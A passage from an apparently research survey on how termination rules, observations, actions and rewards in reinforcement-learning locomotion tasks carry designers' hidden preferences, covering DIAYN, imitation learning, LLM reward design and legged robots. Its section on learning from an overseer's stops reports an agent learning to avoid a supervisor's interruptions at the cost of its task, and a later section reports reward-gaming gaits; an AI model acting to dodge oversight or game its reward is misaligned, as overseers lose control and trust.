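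The study also included a simulated Ant with eight joints, which learned from camera images. With no reward for progress and no end-of-episode signal, it developed what Burda and colleagues call a walking-like behaviour. This counts against the strongest version of the hidden-design thesis, since neither a reward for speed nor a zero value after a fall could have produced it. However, the evidence is a video. They had no good measure of how well the Ant walked, because the usual score measures progress along a track and a curiosity-driven Ant may walk in any direction.

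### Skills that depend on the fall rule

Another substitute rewards variety. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method known as DIAYN, after the title's initials. At the start of each episode, the software draws a skill number z from N possibilities, and the policy receives z along with its observations. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a single state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z is in use. The policy then earns

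reward = log q(z|s) − log(1/N)

With 20 skills, the reward is log 20, or about 3.0, in a state that identifies the skill with certainty, and zero in a state where the discriminator does no better than chance. Another term encourages random actions, which pushes the skills apart.

On Gym's hopper, some of the resulting skills balanced, some hopped forwards or backwards, and some dived. Several stood or hopped for a whole episode and would have earned at least 1,000 under Gym's reward. Policies trained directly on that reward typically earn 1,000 to 3,000. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the skills as learned without any reward function.

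An appendix to their paper shows that the method's reward affects whether the agent learns to avoid falling. The term −log(1/N) is the same for every policy, but removing it changes which behavior is best. Because log q(z|s) is never positive, the best agent without the constant would end the episode as soon as possible. With the constant, the reward is non-negative whenever the discriminator does at least as well as chance, which, they write, encourages the agent to stay alive. A footnote adds that one can drop the constant in tasks like mountain car, where a car has to reach a hilltop and a quick ending is desirable. A designer has to know whether ending the episode is good or bad to choose between the two versions, so the choice requires knowledge about the task.

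They also give a more principled reason for the constant. If every skill eventually reached a state where the discriminator couldn't tell the skills apart, such as one where all the robot's sensors are broken, the robot would receive zero reward forever, just as it does after termination. The argument fits broken sensors better than a fallen hopper, which can lie on the floor in many recognisably different positions.

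Voelcker and colleagues ran DIAYN on the Control Suite's hopper, where a fall doesn't end the episode. They trained 20 skills and published pictures of eight from one run. In nearly all of them the hopper settled into a pose within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there.

This follows from the reward formula. A hopper that holds a pose no other skill uses earns about 3.0 on every step, for a discounted total of about 300, and no movement can earn more. A hopping skill earns less whenever it passes through a state that another skill also visits. Under Gym's fall rule, however, a hopper that takes 20 steps to collapse into its own distinctive pose collects at most about 55 before the episode ends, while one that stays up can still approach 300. Gym's limits on height and lean also leave few upright poses, which is probably why many skills there differ in speed and direction instead. The fall rule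 thus has an objective effect on DIAYN, because it changes which skills are best even though the formula stays the same.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the termination rule, because the two hoppers also differ in body and starting states, and Voelcker and colleagues wrote their own version of DIAYN. A DIAYN run on Gym's hopper with only the termination rule removed would have isolated it, but they report none.

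Laskin and colleagues found the same frozen poses on the Control Suite's walker and quadruped, so the result isn't limited to one body. They illustrate the weakness in the objective with a grid of 100 squares and four skills. Each skill can step onto a different neighbouring square and stay there. The discriminator then identifies every skill perfectly, even though the agent has explored only four squares.

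Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) is the best evidence that an agent can learn to move without early termination. It rewards the agent for state transitions unlike those it has seen before, so an agent that holds a frozen pose gets little reward because it keeps repeating the same transition. With no task reward and no rule ending the episode after a fall, the walker learned to balance and move, and the quadruped learned to flip upright and walk.

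The hopper results fit together as follows:

| Substitute reward | Gym's hopper, where a fall ends the episode | Control Suite's hopper, with fixed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | Stands and balances | Scores near zero |
| DIAYN | Balances, hops and dives | Holds static poses |

Deleting the task reward can't show how much of the hopping came from the algorithm and how much from the task. The fall rule with a constant reward produced standing, and DIAYN without the rule produced poses. Hopping appeared when DIAYN and the rule were combined, so it may not be meaningful to ask how much each contributed. The test also doesn't separate the effects of a fall, which stops the rewards, puts the hopper back on its foot and prevents practice on the floor. Any of these could matter. Burda and colleagues separated the effect of stopping the rewards from that of returning to the start, but not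 on the hopper.

Reports of reward-free learning on Gym's tasks therefore need careful reading. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) describes hopping and walking that emerged with Gym's reward set to zero, and credits them to a diversity objective. But setting the reward to zero doesn't by itself remove the fall rule. Some later researchers have avoided the problem by choosing other tasks. *ComSD* (2023), for example, uses the Control Suite because agents there have to learn balance without an external signal.

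### Imitation with a built-in survival bonus

In imitation learning, demonstrations take the place of the task reward. The adversarial version trains a discriminator D(s, a) to estimate the probability that an action a in state s came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner then earns a reward for looking like the expert, commonly

reward = −log(1 − D)

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this reward acts as a survival bonus whatever the demonstrations contain, because it can't be negative.

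Their example has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Consider a learner that makes one detour, going from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the learner's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. Moving from 2 to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but only a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never steps back from 2 to 1, so that move earns zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

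Expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

Detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The learner gets a higher return by going round the loop again than by copying the expert, so perfect imitation isn't the best response to this reward. The expert's route would give the higher return only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were below about 0.02. The example doesn't prove that training would end in a loop, because a real discriminator keeps changing as the learner changes.

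Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how well a policy could perform with the bias alone. They trained one on Gym's hopper with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 for every state and action, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the policy scored about 1,000. That is a third of the expert's score and more than the score of behavioural cloning, which learns by copying the demonstrated actions. This setup is equivalent to the earlier constant-reward experiment, and the score again matches what a hopper gets by standing still. A good imitation score on this task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

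The same bias hurts learning when the expert finishes quickly. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward, the arm completely failed to learn the task from 600 human demonstrations.

A designer can switch to log D, which is never positive, but then the learner gains by ending the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared the options in small grid worlds. The table gives the percentage of 60 test runs that succeeded. The constant rewards come from fixing D at 0.5, and the task with four doors ends when the agent opens any of them.

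| Reward | Reach a goal | Use a key, then reach a goal | Open the right door of four | Open the red door, then the blue | Reach a goal past lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned reward after the end | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

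In the simplest task, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so a constant reward of −0.69 specifies the task completely. The same reward does much worse when opening the wrong door or stepping into lava also ends the episode. Jena and colleagues explain that with four doors, the agent simply goes to the nearest one.

The fifth row of the table is the repair that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed. Their software adds the absorbing state to the recorded data explicitly, with an extra input that marks it, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. The return after the last real step T becomes

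r(last state and action) + γ × r(absorbing) + γ² × r(absorbing) + …

Suppose the absorbing state in the three-state example also earns 0.69 per step, as it would if the discriminator rated it equally likely to come from either set of data. If the other rewards stay the same, the expert's route is now worth 69.7 and the detour 69.0, because finishing early no longer forfeits reward. With this method, the arm quickly learned to reach the block. A designer no longer has to know in advance whether ending an episode is good, because the discriminator learns this from the demonstrations. For example, if the expert hopper never falls, the discriminator can learn to give a low reward to the state after a fall.

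Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. Their door results support this, although they tested their own adaptation of the method. They prefer the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that a learner may respond to this formula by ending episodes quickly, because an untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert and its early rewards are therefore mostly negative. Jena and colleagues tested only grid worlds, so their results don't show whether the formula is safe for a body that can fall.

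### Learning what an overseer dislikes

If ending an episode can express a preference, a learner might be able to recover the preference from the endings. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied an agent whose overseer has unstated dislikes and can only stop the episode. In their model, each action in each state has a hidden cost, the costs accumulate to a total C, and the overseer stops the agent at each step with probability

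1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where b sets the overseer's patience. Suppose b is 6 and each offence costs 2. The chance of a stop is then about 0.2 per cent per step with a clean record, 12 per cent after two offences and 50 per cent after three.

The agent estimates the costs by finding the values that best explain when stops did and didn't occur. Every step without a stop is also evidence, so the agent has more data than the number of stops suggests. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in each estimated cost shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of visits to that state and action. Learning is slower when stops are almost certain or almost impossible, because another costly action then barely changes the probability of a stop.

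They tested a practical version in a driving game that rewards the agent for overtaking. In one experiment, the simulated passenger disliked picking up coins, which the agent could learn only from the passenger's stops. The agent scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for an ordinary learner and 5.9 for one that also received a fixed penalty for each stop. In another experiment, five people watched recorded drives and stopped them when they felt continual discomfort, and a model fitted to their 512 stops was used as the passenger. The three agents scored 8.3, 4.9 and 7.4, in the same order. When the first agent also subtracted its estimated costs from the reward, its score rose to 11.8 in this experiment but fell to 6.0 in the coin experiment.

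These scores measure the reward from driving, which a car can collect for longer if it avoids being stopped. They are good evidence that the agent learned to anticipate the stops, but they don't directly measure passengers' comfort. The method also assumes that dislikes add up as the formula describes. Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that an overseer may be biased or may deliberately mislead the agent.

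An agent can make this inference only if the stops reflect what the overseer wants. In the lunar lander study by Pronovost and colleagues, the lander lost its ability to land because it learned to avoid the supervisor's stops. The learner sees much the same record of stops whether or not they reflect what the overseer wants, so the designer has to decide whether to treat them as information about the task.

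## Removing or automating the whole task design

Most of the experiments so far changed one design choice, such as the fall rule on Gym's hopper or the starting poses in Bullet, and kept the rest. They don't show how the choices within a task compare, or how much work went into making them fit together. Researchers have investigated these questions by removing design choices from finished tasks, and by having programs make the choices instead of people.

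### Shaping a task and modelling it

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes and colleagues use "environment shaping" in a fairly narrow sense. The designer may change the starting states or the transition rule of the task an agent trains in, but can't change the task that tests it. In one example, an agent on a grid has to pick up an axe and catch a deer. Ordinary deer move away from it. The shaped version adds easy deer that walk towards the agent, and once it has caught those, only the difficult ones remain.

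"Ecological Reinforcement Learning" makes the deer in a simulated hunting task easy to catch early in training, as an alternative to adding reward terms. Its theoretical argument uses Kakade and Langford's measure of the mismatch between the states a learner visits and those the best policy visits. Easy deer reduce this mismatch because even an untrained agent reaches states that a skilled hunter would visit.

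Park and colleagues widened the term to cover rewards, observations, actions, goals, starting states and termination, and defined it formally as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let E be a reference version of the task, which the designer builds without worrying about whether a robot can learn it. Let f stand for all the changes the designer then makes. The designer looks for

the f that gives the highest J(π\*, test task),
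where π\* is the policy with the highest J(π, f(E))

J is the expected return. The inner problem is ordinary training on the shaped task. In the outer problem, the designer trains a policy, scores it in a test task with no shaping, revises f and repeats. If a shaped task is easy to learn but teaches the wrong behaviour, the policy scores poorly in the test task.

The definition depends on the distinction between modelling and shaping. Modelling describes the situation the robot will face, including its body, the objects around it and their usual positions. Shaping covers the changes a designer makes to help learning. Park and colleagues want researchers to report the two separately. They complain that many papers describe the finished task but give no procedure that others could repeat on another robot.

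Separating the test task from training aids would require a designer to decide where Walker2D's height limit belongs. If the test task rewards speed and never ends early, a fast crawl gets full credit, and the height limit is only a training aid. If the designer would reject a crawl at any speed, the ban on crawling belongs in the test task. Gymnasium trains and scores the walker under the same limit, so designers don't have to decide.

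The definition is weakest where it matters most for hidden reward design. Park and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the test task properly, which they acknowledge is hard. In their formula, the designer revises f using only the test score, so the formula doesn't cover a designer who lowers a torque limit because the gait looks ugly.

### Removing one choice at a time

Park and colleagues applied their definition to three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a suite of robot tasks for a simulator that runs thousands of copies in parallel. In Humanoid, a humanoid robot runs. In Anymal, a four-legged robot follows commanded velocities, and in AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object without dropping it. For each task, they replaced one human-made choice at a time with a plain version: policy outputs sent directly to the motors as torques, the raw simulator state, a single starting state,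 a single goal, or a time limit with no other termination. They scored every policy in the fully unshaped task.

| Change to the training task | Humanoid | AllegroHand | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all human-made choices kept) | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| Raw actions | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| Raw observations | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 705 | 0 | −43 |
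| Single starting state | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |
| Single goal | – | 141,155 | −2,516 |

Higher numbers are better throughout. Park and colleagues don't state how many runs or random seeds they used for each number, so any number could come from a single run. The large gaps are probably real, but a difference like the one between −45 and −17 may not be.

The humanoid's column is strong evidence for the doubt about simple rewards. The humanoid kept 69 per cent of its score when a sparse reward replaced the hand-made one, but only 9 per cent without early termination and almost nothing with raw actions or raw observations. It would therefore be misleading to credit this humanoid's running to its reward formula, which mattered less than early termination or the design of the action and observation spaces.

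Still, at least two of the three big losses occurred because training failed to find better policies that existed. The test had no fall rule, so the humanoid trained without one had practised under the test conditions, yet it scored less than a tenth as much as the humanoid trained with one. The raw simulator state contains everything used to compute the human-made observations, so some policy that receives the raw state must do at least as well as one that receives those observations.

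The loss from raw actions may come from weak motors. The humanoid already used torque control, and the human-made part was a scale that turned each output into a suitable torque. If the outputs stay in the usual range of −1 to 1, removing the scale leaves at most about one newton-metre at each joint, which is too little for the body to stand. Motor strength is a property of the robot, so by Park and colleagues' own distinction it belongs to modelling, and removing the scale tells us little about how designers express their intent.

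The choices rank differently in the other columns. The hand learned nothing useful without its detailed reward, but it lost less than half its score with raw actions. Training on a single goal nearly quadrupled its score. By Park and colleagues' definitions, the unshaped test also has a fixed goal, which would favour a policy trained only on that goal. However, training on a single goal ruined Anymal's score.

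Removing early termination did not hurt Anymal, which scored −43 without the rule and −45 with it. Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improves training in all three tasks, but their table supports this only for the humanoid and the hand. A four-legged robot may fall too seldom for the rule to matter much, but they didn't test that. Because termination was decisive in two tasks and made almost no difference in the third, these results don't support a general ranking of the design choices.

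### Why improving one part at a time gets stuck

Park and colleagues also asked whether a designer could improve an unshaped task step by step. Their search considered one component at a time, starting with the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and kept the human-made version wherever it raised the test score. Even with the human-made versions available and at most 64 combinations to consider (six components with two versions each), the search could get stuck, because each of the three tasks had several combinations that no single change improved. These combinations differed from one another in two to four components.

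In a made-up example, a robot scores 10 with its current reward and observations. Switching to a reward for matching a commanded speed lowers the score to 4, because the policy can't observe the robot's speed. Adding speed to the observations while keeping the old reward lowers the score to 9, because the extra input is a distraction. Making both changes would raise the score to 50, but a designer who tries them separately rejects both and stays at 10.

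If each combination has only one noisy score, a few will look better than their neighbours by luck, so some of the dead ends that Park and colleagues found may not be real. But their general point seems right, and it weakens many experiments that changed only one design choice, such as the test of target angles as actions on Bullet tasks designed around torques.

### Programs that design the task

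Language models can write reward functions as code. The best-known system that uses them this way is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, has it write a batch of reward functions, and trains a policy on each. It then returns the best reward function to the model with training statistics so that the model can write a better batch. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

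Eureka wrote only rewards and kept the rest of the task design, which people had already tuned. Park and colleagues tested it on other parts of the Anymal task, using GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates. They scored each policy as e^(−distance from the command), so a perfect score is 1. The human design scored 0.973.

| What Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
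| Observations | 0.967 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

A steady error of 0.03 gives the human score, and one of 1.6 gives a score of 0.196. Eureka could match people on any one component when people supplied the rest, but it failed when it had to design two components that fit together. The test was a little harsh, since Eureka had the same 80 candidates to find a pair as to find a single component, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

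Later attempts at joint design have done better. In *Agent²*, Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 redesign the observations, actions and rewards of existing benchmarks, including MuJoCo's ant, humanoid, hopper and walker. The redesign improved results in 83 per cent of task-algorithm pairings. The ant's score with TD3 rose by 55 per cent, from 3,854 to 5,981. Other gains were small, and the hopper's score with PPO stayed at about 3,450 even after the program had also tuned the learning algorithm. The program started from tasks that already worked, which is much easier than starting from nothing. It also left starting states and termination unchanged, so the benchmark's fall rules still applied.

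Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, set a harder problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the raw simulator state and wrote two programs, one to compute the observations and one to compute the reward. In each of 30 rounds it revised an earlier design, and the software trained three policies on the result. The only guidance was a human-written test of success. For a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, success meant staying up for 500 steps under sideways shoves of 150 to 400 newtons while drifting less than 10 centimetres on average.

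The best design for the Go1, revised using feedback, succeeded 48 per cent of the time over ten fresh training runs, while designs the model wrote without feedback averaged 21.5 per cent. In a second task, where a robot arm had to follow a moving target, joint design reached 45 per cent and rewriting only the reward reached 70. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the model made the observations needlessly complicated. Joint design did better on two grid puzzles, succeeding 99 and 85 per cent of the time, compared with 19 and 1 per cent for rewriting only the reward. It was the only method that didn't fail badly on any task.

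These figures also show why a design needs retesting after a search. The winning design for the Go1 scored 55 per cent during the search but 48 per cent on retraining, and the one for the arm dropped from 67 to 45 per cent. Such drops are expected after picking the best of 30 noisy results.

Only one of these language-model systems also writes the termination rule. *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) uses several GPT-4o agents to turn a written description into a complete task, including the simulator code, and then train a policy. In 20 attempts per task, it produced a working policy 95 per cent of the time for balancing a pole on a cart, 75 per cent for driving a car up a hill, and between 30 and 45 per cent for three custom problems such as drone delivery. The corresponding rates for a single GPT-4o were 45 per cent, 40 per cent, and between 5 and 20 per cent. None of these tasks involves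 legs, and all have a short list of possible actions.

Joint design is also possible without a language model. In *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast and Nieße (2025) described a task with 15 adjustable settings covering training data, observations, rewards, episodes and actions, and used a standard search method to set them all together. On all five of their power-grid tasks, the search beat their hand-made design. A conventional solver can compute the right answer for a power grid, so they could score each policy against it, but locomotion researchers have no such answer to compare with. Wolgast and Nieße also had to list the options before searching, and they warn that a search like this may tailor the task to one learning algorithm.

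So the collapse that Park and colleagues saw with GPT-4 isn't a general barrier. But none of these systems has designed a whole locomotion task, with its resets, fall rule, actions, observations and reward, from a bare simulator. All the language models in these tests now have successors, so this gap may reflect what researchers have tried more than what is possible.

### What the score leaves out

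A program that designs a task still needs a person to define success, as someone did by choosing the 10 centimetres in the Go1 task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) criticises Eureka for this, because it refines rewards against an existing measure of performance and can't define good performance itself.

Automated design is a useful test for hidden preferences because a program that receives only a score can't respond to an ugly gait as a person can. The resulting behaviour is therefore unlikely to reflect any preference that the score leaves out.

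*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six automatic reward designers under equal training budgets, with every other part of the task fixed. Two of the researchers watched the resulting policies and rated them. On HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three-quarters of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward, not in the training.

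Only two raters, both from the research team, judged naturalness, but their verdict on the humanoids is hard to dispute because 70 of their 73 ratings on HumanoidBench were zero. They were much less sure what natural movement would look like on tasks with robot arms.

The test is imperfect because a language model is trained on a great deal of human-written task code. Jaswal and colleagues found that their program kept adding penalties for jerky movement, which the success test didn't require. It may have added them because they help learning, or because human designers usually add them. Either way, some of human designers' conventions can affect the robot's behavior without anyone stating them.

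### How people design tasks in practice

Few surveys of practice exist, and most concern rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on driving. The researchers behind eight of them described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained a policy, watched the results and adjusted the weights, repeating the process until the policy was satisfactory. Knox and colleagues also examined ten papers in detail to see whether they reported the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a time step. Only one paper reported all four in full, and Knox and colleagues had to contact the researchers behind the other nine.

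That last figure is probably the most relevant here. A reader of those nine papers could not have worked out what the policy was trained to do, because the value of a crash depends on the termination rule and the discount factor as well as the penalty. Locomotion benchmarks with public code are better in this respect.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They then watched 30 experts design a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible fed, but it can't eat while thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Even so, 53 per cent of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy was not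 the one they wanted. They tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, while the algorithm adds up the rewards over an episode.

The study also found that 68 per cent of the experts had fitted their reward to their algorithm or settings. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by how well agents learned the real task from them. The rankings were largely uncorrelated when the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm changed. A four-number reward can therefore be the product of a long search and can depend on settings that aren't in the formula. I expect fall rules and starting poses to have the same problem, but these studies didn't cover them.

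Park and colleagues believe that most robotics researchers spend their time on the task without changing the learning algorithm. They point out that IsaacGymEnvs uses standard algorithms with default settings and simple networks. The claim is plausible, but they support it with one suite rather than a survey.

The most detailed record of task design work comes from *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), in which a Claude agent tuned a rough-terrain task for a four-legged robot. Khandelwal and Gupta set the broad goals, while the agent edited the code, launched training runs and decided what to try next. It ran more than 70 experiments in 14 waves. In the best experiment, 97 per cent of episodes lasted to the time limit, and the last two waves did not improve on that result.

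The log records trial and error that a paper reporting only the final settings would leave out. Early runs kept freezing, and the agent traced this to terrain with boxes and steps. It switched to rough ground and slopes, so a software fault helped determine what "rough terrain" meant for this robot. It then copied four reward terms from someone else's published code, including one for a diagonal gait and one for left-right symmetry. At first it made the penalties so strong that every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground.

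### Ways to count the work

Whether a "simple reward" understates the design work depends on how one measures that work. The easiest measure is the number of tuned constants, in the reward and outside it, which anyone can count if the code is public. But some constants may hardly matter, as with Walker2D's settings, and some design choices involve no constants. For example, part of Anymal's observation code rotates the body's velocity into the robot's own frame of reference. This step has nothing to tune, but it belongs to the observation design whose removal ruined the result. It is also unclear where to stop counting. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of humanoid training, argues that the rules for moving to harder practice, the evaluation statistics and the reference motions all stand in for the designer's intent, as the reward does.

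Another measure is the number of attempts, which is easy to record for automated designers. Eureka used 80 candidates on Anymal, and Jaswal and colleagues used 30. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a search for a program that writes good rewards for a Unitree Go2 quadruped took about 300 training runs and 50 million language-model tokens (pieces of text), counting both input and output. People rarely publish such counts. When they do, the count includes repairs as well as design, as in Khandelwal and Gupta's frozen simulations, and leaves out the attempts behind any borrowed code. A skilled designer also needs fewer attempts to express the same intent.

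The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how much intent the designer supplied. Choosing the best of 16 candidates conveys at most 4 bits of information (2⁴ = 16), so five such choices convey at most 20. A designer conveys far more by writing the success test or the first draft of the reward.

The ablations by Park and colleagues suggest a third measure, the loss when a choice is removed. Its advantage is that it measures consequences, but the individual losses don't sum to the total. The humanoid's five losses come to 26,026 points, more than three times the 7,554 available to lose, because several choices were each necessary. A loss can also be too small when another choice does the same job, as may have happened with Gym's hopper. The loss also depends on what replaces the choice, as the humanoid's missing torque scale shows. A large loss doesn't imply that a choice carried any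 intent, since a bad learning rate could ruin the score just as thoroughly.

Researchers can also measure people's time directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) recorded how long 11 practitioners took to choose between reward functions on someone else's behalf, with and without a measure of how well each function matched that person's preferences. The practitioners also answered questions about workload. This approach comes closest to the ordinary meaning of effort, but its results depend heavily on who takes part. Choosing between finished rewards for a grid puzzle is also very different from designing a walking task.

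Park and colleagues propose benchmarks that would measure the total effort of getting a robot to do something new, starting from an unshaped task and comparing against a human design. These would at least count the work on resets, actions and termination as well as the reward, but not the work of deciding what the test should reward, which the benchmark's designers would have done beforehand.

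## Reports from legged robots

A bad policy can break a real robot, so legged-robot designers choose some settings for reasons that don't apply to simulated benchmarks. Several teams have still described their reward formulas as unusually simple. Their papers also list many of the other settings, so a reader can check which of those encode the preferences that longer formulas include.

### Short reward formulas on two kinds of robot

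Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with what they call just two reward terms, one for speed and one for energy. When the aim is top speed, the first term is

v_x × exp(−v_y²/σ₁ − ω²/σ₂)

where v_x is the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed and ω the turning rate, and σ₁ and σ₂ set how much drift the designers tolerate. This one term therefore rewards running fast, running straight and not turning. The second term is

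−λ × (mechanical power + motor heating + 42 − 200)

The 42 accounts for the battery, and the 200 is a survival bonus that Mahankali and colleagues added so that the robot wouldn't end episodes early to avoid the energy penalty. Together the two constants make the term positive whenever movement and heating use less than 158 watts. With λ at 0.005, the value in their tuned comparison policies, a robot that stays up with its motors idle would receive 0.79 per step, compared with 1.5 for following a commanded speed perfectly. The energy term therefore also substantially rewards the robot for not falling.

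The learning algorithm also affects the resulting behaviour. Ordinary training adds the task reward and the energy term with a fixed weight. Mahankali and colleagues instead looked for the policy that uses the least energy among those with the highest task return. Their method trains a second policy on the task alone and increases the weight on the task whenever the main policy falls behind it. In simulation, the resulting policy reached 2.86 metres per second. Ordinary PPO reached 2.12 without the energy term, and between 1.37 and 1.64 with eight fixed weights. The real robot reached about 2.5 and was still accelerating when the run ended.

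In a harder task, where the robot follows changing speed commands, the new algorithm with two reward terms did about as well as PPO with a standard reward that has many more terms. PPO with the same two terms did poorly. Of the two algorithms, only PPO needed the extra terms for this robot.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They used fewer than ten reward terms, where earlier projects often used more than 20. The terms cover forward and sideways speed, turning speed, foot height, closeness to a default pose, parallel feet, uncrossed feet, staying alive, an upright torso and smooth commands.

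Both teams specified a good deal more than the reward:

| Setting | Mahankali and colleagues, commanded speeds | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends early if | Any part but a foot makes contact, or power exceeds 800 watts | The torso or any other part but a foot touches the ground |
| Actions | 12 target angles around a nominal pose, with gains of 20 and 0.5 | Target angles, bounded by each joint's distance from its limits |
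| Observations | Joint angles and speeds, direction of gravity, past actions, timing signals, and an estimate of body velocity | Readings rescaled during training |
| Commands | Forward speeds start within ±1 m/s and can rise to 10 m/s | A new command every 10 seconds, with a 20 per cent chance of standing still |
| Terrain | Bumps of up to 5 cm | A mix of flat and rough ground |
| Other aids | A model of the motors, and randomised physics | Pushes, randomised physics and gains, mirrored training data, and penalties that grow as episodes get longer |

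Some preferences moved from the reward to these settings. Seo and colleagues have no reward term for a symmetrical gait, but they add mirror images of the robot's experience to the training data, partly to encourage symmetry. They use the robot's commands to teach it to stand still. The alive reward, the torso penalties and the termination rule all discourage falling.

The discount factor determines how much future reward a robot loses when a fall ends the episode. Seo and colleagues found that 0.97 worked well for walking. At that value, the robot loses about 33 times the usual reward per step, compared with 100 times at 0.99.

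Other parts of the design did become simpler. Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward for both robots and for three learning algorithms, which would be unlikely to work if each weight needed careful tuning. They also found that the action bounds that had helped stabilise training were no longer necessary once the rest of the recipe was in place. They recommend removing the bounds if the robot can't produce enough torque, and a narrow target range restricts torque in the same way.

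The claim that such a reward leaves the style of movement open is weaker. Seo and colleagues write that they don't aim to enforce a particular style, yet four of the nine terms concern foot height, foot placement and the default pose. The algorithm also affects style. In experiments for the earlier *FastTD3* (2025), PPO and a newer algorithm learned notably different humanoid gaits from the same reward function.

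### Termination as an open design tool

In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) make termination the main way of specifying how a robot should move. They trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 motors, to walk and climb. The designer writes each requirement as a limit, such as a maximum torque of 3 newton-metres, and the software turns any violation into a probability of termination.

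It first measures by how much the robot has broken each limit i, and calls this cᵢ. It then divides by cᵢ(max), a running average of the worst recent violations of the same limit. The probability of termination is

δ = largest over i of [ pᵢ × min(cᵢ/cᵢ(max), 1) ]

where pᵢ is the highest probability that the designer allows for that limit. Finally, the software multiplies the present reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. The value of the step becomes

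(1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′))

The simulation doesn't have to stop when a violation occurs. The learner receives the average effect of a random termination while the robot carries on, so it can still practice correcting the violation.

Suppose a knee motor with a limit of 3 newton-metres produces 4, the worst recent excess was 2, and pᵢ is 0.25. The excess is half the worst, so δ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and an expected return of 100 from this step falls to 87.5. Each violation therefore removes a fraction δ of the return that ordinary termination would remove. If the robot repeats the violation for ten steps, the weight on later rewards falls to 26 per cent.

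The running average makes enforcement stricter as the robot improves. Once the worst recent excess has dropped to 1 newton-metre, the same violation gives a δ of 0.25, twice the earlier value. The formula uses only the largest violation, so if a robot is already breaking one limit badly, breaking another slightly doesn't increase δ.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for the limits that the robot should never break: contact by the body or knees, and a force of more than 50 newtons on a foot. For the others, pᵢ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that an unskilled robot can explore. They also sort the limits by purpose:

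| Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|
| Safety and transfer to the real robot | Body and knee contact, foot force, joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, rate of change of commands |
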